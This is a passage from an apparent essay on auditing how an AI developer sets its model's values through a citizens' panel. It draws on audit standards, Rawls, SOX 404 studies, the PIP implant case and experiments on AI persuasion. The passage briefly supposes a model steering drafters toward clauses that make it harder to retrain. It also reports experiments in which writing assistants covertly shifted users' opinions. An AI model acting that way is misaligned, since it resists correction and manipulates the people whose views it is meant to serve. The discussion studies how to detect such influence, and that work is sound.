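A deviation doesn't always mean the result is wrong. The board may have approved the right text and forgotten to sign the minutes. According to the PCAOB, a control can be effective without being perfect. The auditor has to find the cause, because four notes missing after a computer crash are less worrying than four missing from a checker who invented her results. In *AS 2315*, the PCAOB says that an irregularity ordinarily calls for a wider look at the audit than an error.

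The exception rate alone can be misleading. Suppose the revised document has 80 new clauses and the drafting log lists no author for three of them, a rate just under 4%. Two of the three only correct spelling, but the third sets out when the model may refuse an instruction from the developer. That clause could matter more than the other 79, so an auditor who reported only that the rate was below 5% would leave out what may be the most important finding. A control that operates only once has no exception rate. For example, if the board had to vote before training began and training began first, the control failed.

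ISAE 3402 lets an auditor treat a deviation as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, and the auditor must do extra work to become highly certain that it does not represent the rest. In a type 2 report, the auditor must also disclose every deviation found in testing, including those that did not affect the opinion. A reader who cares a great deal about one clause can then reach a different judgement from the auditor's.

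Before concluding, the auditor asks the developer to sign a letter confirming its original statement and that it has handed over all relevant information. If the developer refuses, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. The developer should also use the letter to disclose any known occasions when controls did not operate as described. A dishonest manager can still lie in the letter, but will find it harder to claim later that nobody asked for this information.

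Suppose the draw, the comparisons and the board's approval were all in order, but the auditor finds in the network logs that two drafters used an unregistered grammar assistant, which runs on a language model and sometimes rewrites whole sentences. If the procedure's definition of an AI tool clearly covers the assistant, the auditor has found a breach of the disclosure rule, and perhaps of the ban on AI drafting, and must decide whether it is serious enough to change the audit opinion. If the procedure doesn't define the term, the auditor and the developer will argue about whether the assistant counts, so the definition should be settled before the panel begins.

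### Why auditors can certify these claims

An auditor can be far more confident that the board approved a text on 20 August than that the values in the text are the panel's own. The approval left a record when it happened, and a written rule defines what counts as approval, so two auditors with the same minutes should agree. The auditor also knows where to look, because the board held a known number of meetings and the minutes should cover all of them. Likewise, once the auditor has established that the comment file is complete, they know where to find all 2,400 comments. Each comment should have been through the same steps, so a random sample supports a conclusion about the rest.

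Some controls in the panel's procedure meet these conditions better than others. The auditor cannot use sampling to confirm that "staff disclosed every AI tool", because nobody has a list of undisclosed tools to sample from. The auditor can certify a narrower statement, that every AI tool appearing in the developer's licences, invoices and network logs is also on the register. Those records would not show a drafter's use of a chatbot on her own phone.

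### Limits that lie inside the method

Staff can follow a weak procedure perfectly. If the developer's rule allows three mismatches before anyone has to act, a checker who finds three and does nothing has complied. An audit that covers the procedure's design should catch this weakness, but the auditor judges each design against the purposes set for it. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor should consider whether those purposes are reasonable, which gives grounds to object if, for example, the developer has set no purpose for the wording of the questions put to citizens. An auditor who accepts the list of purposes without one for the wording will not test how staff arrived at the questions, even if they asked a chatbot to write them.

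The developer can also exclude a contractor's own controls from the audit by using what ISAE 3402 calls the carve-out method, in which the developer's description of its system covers what the contractor does but not those controls. If an outside firm ran the condensing tool, the auditor might test how the developer supervised that firm without examining how the firm set up the tool. The report has to disclose the exclusion, but someone who reads only that the panel's procedure passed an audit would not know that, in that case, the audit excluded the part with the most AI in it.

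Other influences may fall outside the procedure, such as citizens' chats with the developer's chatbot, the instructions an engineer writes to define what the tool counts as the same point, or a model's interpretation of the approved text when it writes training examples. Unless the procedure covers these things, they cannot breach it, and the auditor has no reason to test them. The developer can extend the procedure to cover the engineer's instructions and perhaps some of the training data, but it can hardly set rules for what 1,000 people do at home before they write in.

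## When does following the procedure show that the result is sound?

Suppose the auditor of the citizens' panel finds no deviations. What that implies about the values in the revised document depends on how the procedure relates to its result. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes three possibilities by asking whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure and, if there is, whether any procedure is sure to produce a result that meets it.

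### Cakes, trials and bets

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is a group of people who want to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece, so the cutter does best by making the pieces equal. The standard of equal shares exists before the procedure begins, and the procedure guarantees it as long as the cutter can cut accurately and wants as much cake as possible. Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

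A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The standard is again independent of the procedure: the court should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence. But no set of legal rules achieves this every time. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person, and Rawls says this kind of injustice "springs from no human fault".

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for judging the result. Rawls's example is gambling. Nobody can say in advance who ought to end up with the money, but if the players join in freely, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero, then any final distribution is fair.

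| Kind | Is there an independent standard? | Is a procedure sure to meet it? | What a correct procedure shows about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (cake) | Yes | Yes | The result is right |
| Imperfect (trial) | Yes | No | The result is more likely to be right, by an amount that depends on the procedure |
| Pure (fair bets) | No | Does not apply | The result is fair, if the starting conditions were |

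A few steps in the panel's procedure come close to the perfect case. A matching hash, for example, makes it almost certain that the approved text went into training. But no known procedure is sure to produce good values, or even to preserve the meaning of 2,400 comments in a finished document, so value-setting as a whole has to be either a pure or an imperfect case.

### If value-setting is a pure case

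People disagree about how an AI model should behave, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check a decision against. If this is a case of pure procedural justice, the panel's decision is right because the panel reached it fairly, and an auditor would only need to check that the panel followed the procedure. Rawls sees a practical advantage of pure procedural justice in not having to keep track of everyone's changing circumstances. Similarly, an auditor wouldn't have to work out what influenced each of the document's 80 new clauses.

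Rawls insists that people must actually carry out the fair procedure. Almost any distribution of money could result from some series of fair bets, so showing that a distribution could have come about fairly doesn't justify it. On this reading, a developer couldn't replace the panel with a language model that predicts how the 1,000 citizens would vote, however accurate its predictions were. It also couldn't excuse a skipped vote by showing that the text would probably have won.

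Rawls does allow people to simulate one procedure. He derives his principles of justice from the original position, an imagined agreement between parties who don't know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. In a passage reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), he says anyone can enter this position at any time by reasoning under the same restrictions. This works because the parties know nothing that sets them apart, so the same arguments convince all of them. Members of a citizens' panel do know who they are, and they disagree, so one person or model can't deliberate for the rest.

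The pure reading is hard to accept when the result is extreme. Suppose the panel follows every rule and votes for a clause requiring the model to give foreigners worse medical advice. Most people would call the clause wrong, judging it by a standard that doesn't come from the vote. Rawls allows for this by holding that a well-designed social system makes its own outcomes just, but only "within a certain range". A developer could set the range in advance by listing what the panel may not adopt, and the auditor could check the document against the list.

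Within such a range, the pure reading is plausible for many choices. For example, it is hard to see what fact, independent of the procedure, would make it right or wrong for a model to volunteer its opinions less often. If a fair panel votes for that, the vote seems enough to justify the choice.

### If value-setting is an imperfect case

If the condensing tool blurs the meaning of 48 of the comments and the vote goes ahead, the people who wrote them would complain that the ballot doesn't reflect what they said. What they said doesn't depend on the procedure, just as a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on the trial.

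Staff can also get this wrong without breaking a rule. Even under the stricter comparison rule, which makes them redo the work if they find any mismatch among 150 sampled comments, the sample misses all 48 a little less than one time in twenty. Staff would then have followed the procedure and the auditor would give a clean opinion, but the panel would vote on a distorted set of proposals.

The imperfect reading judges the result against what the panel would have chosen if the tool had worked perfectly. This standard applies even though nobody can look up that choice. A jury can't look up who committed the crime either, but it can still convict an innocent person. The standard also helps in designing the procedure. Lawyers can ask which rules of evidence tend to produce correct verdicts, and a developer can try several condensing tools on a set of comments that people have already sorted by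 hand and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

The claim that the values are free of undue AI influence can fall under either the pure or the imperfect reading, depending on what "undue" means. If it means only "against the procedure", a clean process audit establishes the claim by definition, and a second certificate would add nothing. If it means "larger than the rules allow", a permitted tool could have an undue effect even when everyone followed the instructions for using it. The case is then imperfect, and following the procedure is only evidence for the claim.

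Choosing between acceptable values is close to a pure case, so a fair vote can settle it. Getting the citizens' views through the condensing tool, the drafting and the training without distorting them is an imperfect case, so following the procedure doesn't guarantee that the result is sound.

### Fair starting conditions

Rawls's conclusion about gambling depends on fair background conditions. If someone loaded the dice before the players sat down, the game isn't fair, even if nobody breaks a rule at the table. The original position also depends on fair conditions, since the parties must be "fairly situated and treated equally as moral persons" for their agreement to be just.

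In a footnote, Rawls discusses two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. This gives Matthew the stronger threat, and a method of fair division that Rawls attributes to Braithwaite awards Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls objects that a theory of fairness can't simply take people's preferences as given. Counting a panel's votes also takes its members' preferences as given, even though they aren't threatening each other.

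AI may have changed those preferences before the panel met. Chatbots can shift people's opinions, and some members may have spent months talking to the developer's model. If the model has moved many of them towards its own values, the panel can follow every rule and still report those values to the developer as the public's choice. Banning chatbots from the panel's sessions would come too late to prevent this. The developer could ask members at recruitment how much they use chatbots and what they think about the main issues, then compare the views of heavy and light users. Those groups will differ in other ways too, so the comparison would give only a rough idea of the effect.

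AI can also give members unequal influence during the consultation. One member might use a chatbot to send in 40 polished comments while another writes a single comment by hand. If the condensing tool gives more weight to points that come up often, the first member has far more influence over the ballot, even though each has one vote.

### A procedure that limits AI's effect on the vote

A developer can design a vote so that following the rules limits how far AI could have moved the result. Suppose the panel votes on how cautious the model should be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rules make the result the median, which is the middle value when the ballots are ordered from lowest to highest.

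Let AI control a share e of the ballots, for instance because some members copied a chatbot's answer. To raise the result as far as possible, it would put all of these ballots at the top of the scale. The lower half of the ballots would then come entirely from the other voters, who make up 1 − e of the total. The median would therefore fall at this quantile of the other voters' ballots:

0.5 ÷ (1 − e)

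To lower the result as far as possible, AI would put all its ballots at the bottom. They would fill a share e of the lower half and leave 0.5 − e for the other voters, so the median would fall at:

(0.5 − e) ÷ (1 − e)

If AI casts a share e = 10% of 1,000 ballots, then however it votes, the median will lie between about the 400th and 500th of the other 900 ballots, ranked from lowest to highest. Those are the 44th and 56th percentiles of the other voters' ballots.

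| Share of ballots AI controls | Lowest possible result, as a percentile of the other ballots | Highest possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 47 | 53 |
| 10% | 44 | 56 |
| 20% | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 40% | 17 | 83 |

Once AI controls half of the ballots, the other voters no longer limit the result.

The bound is a range of percentiles, which may be narrow or wide on the scale itself. If the other 900 voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, AI can move the median by less than 6 points. But if 450 of them choose 10 and 450 choose 90, the 100 ballots that AI controls can set the median at either 10 or 90. An average would be safer in that case, because 100 ballots at the top of the scale would only raise it from 50 to 55. The median does better when people mostly agree. If the other voters all choose numbers between 28 and 32, averaging 30, the same 100 ballots would raise the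 overall average to 37 but couldn't push the median above 32.

The same reasoning works for yes-or-no votes on the 120 proposals. Suppose a proposal needs more than 500 of the 1,000 votes and AI controls no more than 100. If it gets at least 601 yes votes, at least 501 come from ballots AI didn't control, so it would have passed whatever AI did. If it gets 400 or fewer, it would have failed even with all 100 of AI's votes in favour. An auditor can apply this test without knowing which ballots AI controlled. If only nine of the proposals received between 401 and 600 yes votes, the auditor could say that the other 111 results didn't depend on those ballots.

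The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that the auditor knows e, or at least an upper limit for it. The auditor could interview a random sample of members about how they made their choices. If all 59 members in a sample had decided for themselves, the auditor could apply the sampling rule used for comments and conclude with 95% confidence that e is below 5%. But people who copied a chatbot's answer may not admit it, and any hidden cases would make the limit too low.

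The other assumption is that AI did not sway the remaining voters. If conversations with chatbots had made all 900 of them 10 points more cautious, the bound would still hold, but around a median 10 points too high. The bound also covers only the vote. If the tool kept a popular idea off the ballot, the vote count would not show how that idea would have done.

### Control reports and later corrections

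Company accounts provide some evidence of how well certifying a procedure predicts the result. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires companies and their auditors to report whether the controls over financial reporting are effective. The controls are part of the procedure, and the accounts are the result.

These reports do contain some information about the accounts. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found in 2008 that companies with control weaknesses tended to have lower-quality accruals, the entries that record income and costs before cash changes hands. They attributed the link to honest errors rather than deliberate manipulation. This is only a correlation, though, and bad management might cause both weak controls and poor accounts. If the pattern carried over to value-setting, a clean process audit would be better evidence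 against a lost batch of comments than against AI drafting that someone had hidden.

Other evidence is much less encouraging. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) examined the control reports that companies had issued with accounts they later corrected. The sample included only companies whose errors could be linked to control weaknesses, so every company had a weakness at the time, but only 32.4% had reported one. The others and their auditors had said that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

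A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu found similar results. It covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of these, 134 had reported serious control weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged weaknesses only when they made the correction. So 30% of the 448 companies that acknowledged weaknesses did so in time to warn investors.

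Rice and Weber looked only at companies whose accounts had turned out to be wrong, so the 32.4% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of all clean control reports are wrong. Some companies may report a weakness and fix it before it causes an error, and the sample would not include them. Rice and Weber warn that it is unclear whether their results apply to weaknesses that don't lead to corrections.

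If process audits in general missed that many weaknesses, readers would learn little from a clean certificate. Suppose 20 of every 100 developers have a serious weakness in their value-setting procedure. Audits that catch 32.4% of these weaknesses and raise no false alarms would leave about 14 of the 20 undetected. About 14% of the developers with clean certificates would then have a serious weakness, compared with 20% of all developers. If audits instead caught 87.5% of weaknesses, as in the earlier audit risk example, the share among certified developers would fall to 3%.

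Companies probably failed to report some weaknesses more because of incentives than because the weaknesses were hard to find. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor put in more effort or had recently changed. Companies that had reported a weakness before a correction were also more likely to face penalties afterward than those that hadn't. Class actions were 5 to 10% more likely, and changes in top management 15 to 26% more likely. The researchers think this is because managers who have disclosed a weakness can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

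AI developers could face the same problem. A developer that publishes an audit showing a weakness in its register of AI tools gives critics something to quote, while a competitor that hasn't looked for such weaknesses has nothing to disclose.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. Around 2000, its managers decided to save money by filling some implants with industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, describe how PIP kept purchases of industrial gel out of its records and falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought enough medical gel. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

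PIP couldn't sell the implants in the EU without approval from an outside certifier, known as a notified body, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. The certifier's job was to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design file, and make sure PIP kept to the approved system. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

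Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that a look at the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier had been obliged to check. The EU court ruled in case C-219/15 (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*) that certifiers had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They did have to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps, which could include any of those three. The court also held that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

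TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) similarly defends the company by arguing that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the final products. It also notes that the French criminal courts found TÜV Rheinland to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

The implants failed differently from Rawls's criminal trial, in which everyone follows the rules and the verdict is still wrong. PIP didn't follow its approved procedure, and it gave the auditors documents suggesting that it did. The companies in Rice and Weber's study also had faults in their procedures that the control reports missed. So in practice, a process can be certified and still produce a bad result because the certificate is wrong about the process. More careful auditing can reduce that risk, but it can't help when an audit correctly confirms that staff followed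 an inadequate procedure.

Courts have disagreed about whether more careful auditing would have exposed PIP. A German appeal court thought the fraud was so advanced that nobody could have expected TÜV Rheinland to find it. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court said TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel bought from the authorised supplier and the number of implants made. But if PIP had falsified its invoices well enough, the two numbers would have matched, and only a check with the supplier or a test of the implants would have revealed the fraud.

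In May 2023, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned all or part of several 2021 appeal rulings and sent the case back to a court in Lyon. But one of that day's decisions, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), also held that when there are signs that a device doesn't conform, a certifier must check the devices or the records of raw material purchases, or make unannounced visits. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that French rulings in 2024 accepted that the certifier could be liable for not making such inspections. In January 2026, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to a statement by their lawyer reported in Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

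The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* attributes the long delay in finding the fraud to the lack of laboratory tests on the implants and to certifiers always announcing their audits in advance. *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from the TÜV-Verband, a German association of certifiers, warns that a Commission reform would largely abolish unannounced audits of device makers. The association's members have a financial interest in this work, but the PIP case supports their argument for keeping unannounced audits.

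An auditor of the citizens' panel could follow the same advice by arriving unannounced during drafting and asking to see the version history. The auditor could also test the finished product by showing randomly chosen members the new clauses beside their own comments and asking whether the clauses kept their points. This would be a much weaker test than the laboratory test for implants, which can identify industrial silicone regardless of the paperwork, because a citizen who recognises her own opinion in a clause may have got that opinion from a chatbot.

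## What would "free of undue AI influence" mean, and how could it be measured?

AI influenced the panel's result if the panel would have reached a different result without AI. An auditor who wants to certify the values themselves therefore has to compare the document the panel adopted with the one it would have adopted without AI, which was never written. The auditor then has to decide whether any difference is more than the rules allow.

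### Comparing two versions of one decision

Statisticians describe this kind of comparison with potential outcomes. For panel member i, let Yᵢ(1) be her vote on a clause if the panel uses AI, and Yᵢ(0) her vote if it doesn't, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The effect of AI on her vote is:

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

AI's effect on a member's vote is 1 if it turns her no into a yes, −1 if it turns her yes into a no, and 0 if she would vote the same way with or without AI. The average over all 1,000 members is the effect of AI on support for the clause. Each member votes only once, so the auditor can observe only one of her two potential votes and has to estimate the other from other people.

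AI can change members' minds even if its average effect on support is zero. If it turned 100 members of a 1,000-person panel from no to yes and another 100 from yes to no, support would stay the same although a fifth of the panel had switched. An effect on support also doesn't always change the document. If a clause needs more than half the votes, a rise from 52% to 58% makes no difference to the text, but a rise from 49.5% to 50.5% adds the clause.

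The auditor also has to define "without AI," because someone would still have to process the 2,400 comments. Staff could condense them by hand, or the panel could vote on a random selection, and each alternative gives a different Yᵢ(0). Removing AI doesn't necessarily make the ballot accurate, because tired staff might blur the same comments as the tool. In that case, AI would have no effect, but the ballot would misrepresent those citizens either way. Removing the tool from the procedure is also much easier than finding 1,000 citizens whose opinions no chatbot has influenced.

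### Presence, contribution, effect

"AI influence" can mean that AI was present, that it contributed text, or that it affected the adopted values, and each of these needs different evidence. Suppose a drafter asks a model for a clause telling the developer's AI to admit when it is unsure. The software logs show that AI was present. If half of the model's sentences are in the final text, it also contributed. But if the panel had already voted for such a clause, and any competent drafter would have written much the same thing, the model had almost no effect on the adopted values.

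AI can also affect a draft without contributing any text. The drafter might read the model's version, dislike it, and write her own clause about a problem she first noticed while reading it. Checking the two texts for shared sentences would not detect this effect. An effect is undue only if it also violates some further standard.

### What experiments have found

Several experiments have estimated AI's effect on opinions by comparing people who had AI assistance with people who didn't. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from a writing assistant that used GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, and that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People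 with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% called its suggestions unbalanced.

Some of the same researchers later tested the idea again with newer models. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, attitudes to standardised testing moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted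 none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

AI has also changed people's opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI lost its advantage in a later experiment when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

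When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So if the citizens' panel votes on the afternoon of an AI briefing, an auditor who measures members' opinions six months later could badly underestimate how much the briefing affected the result.

AI can also act as a mediator. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", which helps groups find common ground. One language model writes candidate group statements from the members' opinions, and another predicts which statements the members will endorse. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's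 statements to those of human mediators.

Groups were also less divided after the process. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, then tended to give minority views too much weight after processing the critiques. People can evidently like a statement that doesn't reflect the balance of opinion in the group, so an auditor shouldn't treat the panel's approval of a text as proof that AI had no effect on it.

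A later test comes closer to the developer's condensing tool. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money between charities, some with an AI facilitator and some without. Facilitation had no statistically significant effect on how far the groups agreed, but it changed how much some charities received, which an auditor who measured only agreement would have missed. The main reason seems to be that when the facilitators summarised members' suggestions, they often repeated and formalised unusual ones.

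AI can also affect a group without an official role. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied AI agents that took part without being mediators. When there were few agents, they sped up agreement without changing what the group agreed on. According to the paper, outside observers may be unable to tell when agents have influenced a consensus.

In the writing and persuasion experiments, the AI was told to take a side, so the effects were probably larger than those of a condensing tool with neutral instructions. The charity experiment is better evidence that neutral instructions don't eliminate the effect.

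### Five tests of "undue"

A standard for "undue" AI influence has to separate objectionable effects from welcome ones. If a model points out that two draft clauses contradict each other and staff fix them, AI has changed the document, but few people would mind. Courts have a doctrine of undue influence, developed in disputes such as those over wills, but an audit of value-setting needs a test that can be applied to votes and drafts.

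One definition of undue influence is undisclosed influence. This would cover secret AI drafting, but also a spellchecker that somebody forgot to register. It would miss a registered tool that reshaped the ballot, and an AI may still influence people who know about it. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

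Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI's suggestions after seeing an overview of its values. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from an AI while classifying tissue samples. But rejecting suggestions may not protect people's opinions, since the opinions of people who accepted none still shifted. The tissue finding also may not extend to values, because a tissue sample has a correct classification and most questions about values have no correct answer.

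A test of deception would count false or misleading information, such as a summary claiming that 300 citizens wanted a clause when only 30 did. It would miss an accurate but one-sided summary. AI can persuade people without deceiving them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. Participants were also largely unable to tell them apart, so an auditor looking for deception has to check what the AI told panel members rather than ask them whether it misled them.

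Under a size test, an effect is undue if it exceeds a set amount, for example 3 percentage points of support. The test ignores how the AI had its effect, so it treats a useful correction the same as a manipulative slogan. It also misses a one-point effect that decides a close vote. A variation would compare the AI's effect with how good discussion changes opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the changes that language models cause with those in deliberative polls, in which citizens learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. The paper treats similarity in direction and pattern as initial, but not conclusive, grounds for considering the AI's influence acceptable. An auditor using this method would need a deliberative poll on the panel's own questions.

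Perhaps the most natural meaning of "undue" is that the influence bypassed people's reasoning. Writing assistants plausibly influence people this way. Jakesch and colleagues found that people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas convincing arguments would be expected to shift them gradually. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that AI suggestions direct writers' attention to particular framings, which then affect the ideas they pursue. A test based on this definition would miss the influence of a one-sided argument that people had consciously weighed.

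It is also hard to apply. An AI that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes might be giving people more to reason about, or too much to evaluate. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the AI's long, fast messages left less room for critical thought. If so, they expected its effect to fade faster than that of human persuaders, but it didn't. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments were not designed to identify the mental mechanism behind the shift. An auditor with far less data about each panel member is unlikely to do better.

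Under the remaining test, influence is undue if it served the AI's own goals. This would include a model steering drafters towards clauses that make the model harder to retrain, but not a slant left over from training by accident or one that an employee had put into the tool's instructions. Auditors have no accepted way to establish what a model's goals are. They could list in advance the clauses on which a model's interests might differ from the panel's, such as those on when it may refuse an instruction from the developer, and check whether AI had a larger effect on those clauses than on the rest. This might reveal a suspicious pattern, but it would not establish the model's motive.

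### Which tests could an auditor accept?

Auditors may only measure a subject against suitable criteria. The IAASB's standard ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics that such criteria need:

- Relevance: they produce information that helps users make decisions.
- Completeness: they don't leave out factors that could affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
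- Neutrality: they produce information that is free from bias.
- Understandability: users can understand the resulting information.

All five tests of "undue" are relevant, since someone deciding whether to trust the values would want to know about each kind of influence. The tests do less well on the other characteristics.

| Influence is undue if it... | Complete? | Reliable? | Neutral? | Understandable? |
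|---|---|---|---|---|
| was undisclosed | No, it misses disclosed effects | Yes, once the rules define an AI tool | Yes | Yes |
| was deceptive | No, it misses one-sided truths | Yes, for false statements that can be checked | Yes, if all sides get the same checks | Yes |
| exceeded a set size | No, it ignores the method of influence | Yes, if the comparison and measure are fixed | Only if nobody sets the limit to suit the results | With some explanation |
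| bypassed reasoning | No, it misses one-sided arguments | No | Doubtful, as auditors may excuse views they share | Less than it seems, as readers will disagree about what it covers |
| served the AI's goals | No, it misses accidental bias | No | Doubtful, as auditors may suspect clauses they dislike | Only if the report says what the goals are |

The standard's guidance rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, and the last two tests are roughly that at present. An auditor could use the disclosure test almost as it stands, although it is a rule about the procedure. The deception test would work if it covered only statements that someone can check against a record, such as statements about what the comments said. The size test would work with a fixed limit and a clear definition of "without AI".

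None of these three is complete, but together they cover more. For the citizens' panel, the developer might adopt this standard:

> AI influence is undue if anyone working on the document used an AI tool that was not on the register, if a tool misreported the comments and staff did not correct it before the vote, or if the use of AI changed support for any clause by more than 3 percentage points compared with condensing the comments by hand.

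This definition is specific enough to audit, but it doesn't cover manipulation that moves support by 2 points. The guidance also says that specially designed criteria are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its users, and that users should ideally acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. A certificate that said only "free of undue AI influence" could easily mislead, so the definition has to appear with it. Panel members should also have a say in the 3-point limit, and the developer should commit to it before the vote, for the same reason that it commits to the procedure in advance.

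### Three ways to estimate the effect

The best estimate comes from randomly assigning panel members to an AI-assisted or an unassisted group. The assisted group would read the proposals the tool produced, and the unassisted group would read proposals staff had condensed by hand. Both would have the same amount of time and then vote on the same clauses. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including their past use of chatbots, so the unassisted group's votes stand in for the missing Yᵢ(0) of the assisted group.

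Members have to agree to take part before they learn which group they are in. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people, and AI sceptics in particular, were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI. If sceptics could leave the assisted group once they heard about the tool, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

The auditor also has to compare the groups as assigned, including members of the assisted group who ignored the AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 55 of 100 people access to a language model to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on the model than among the 45 people without access. But the heavy users had chosen to rely on it, and people with no strong view may be more willing to let a model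 write for them. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would have avoided this problem.

A randomised vote doesn't cover the drafting. To check that, the auditor could give a second team the same brief and voting results and have it write the clauses without AI and without seeing the first version. Two people rarely write the same clause, so the auditor needs at least two drafts written without AI to see how much they normally differ. Judges who don't know which draft is which could then say whether the AI-assisted draft differs from the others by more than those differ from each other.

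Abdulhai and colleagues did something similar with 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written and revised by hand in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers gave three language models the same first drafts and the same expert feedback. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, and in some cases a model altered the writer's conclusion. The researchers measured changes in meaning by converting each text into numbers, which may also pick up some changes in style. Even so, the results are a reason to redraft a few clauses that staff say they only asked a model to tidy up.

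The cheapest method is to run the 2,400 comments through tools from several AI developers. If one tool puts a proposal on the ballot and another leaves it out, the ballot depends on which tool staff chose. Agreement between the tools is much less informative and can't show that AI had no effect, because the tools may share a bias. The three models in the essay experiment all pushed in the same direction, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found directional biases in models from several families when they drafted or improved texts on contested topics.

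### A difference of 58% to 52%

Suppose the developer splits the panel of 1,000 into two random groups of 500. In the AI-assisted group, 290 members (58%) support a clause, compared with 260 (52%) in the unassisted group. The estimated effect is 6 points, and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is:

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

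The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.2 to 12.2 points. It includes zero, so by the usual convention the difference is not statistically significant. The developer could truthfully report that the experiment found no significant AI influence, but this would be misleading because the data are also compatible with an effect of 12 points. With groups of this size, an experiment would miss a real 6-point effect slightly more than half the time.

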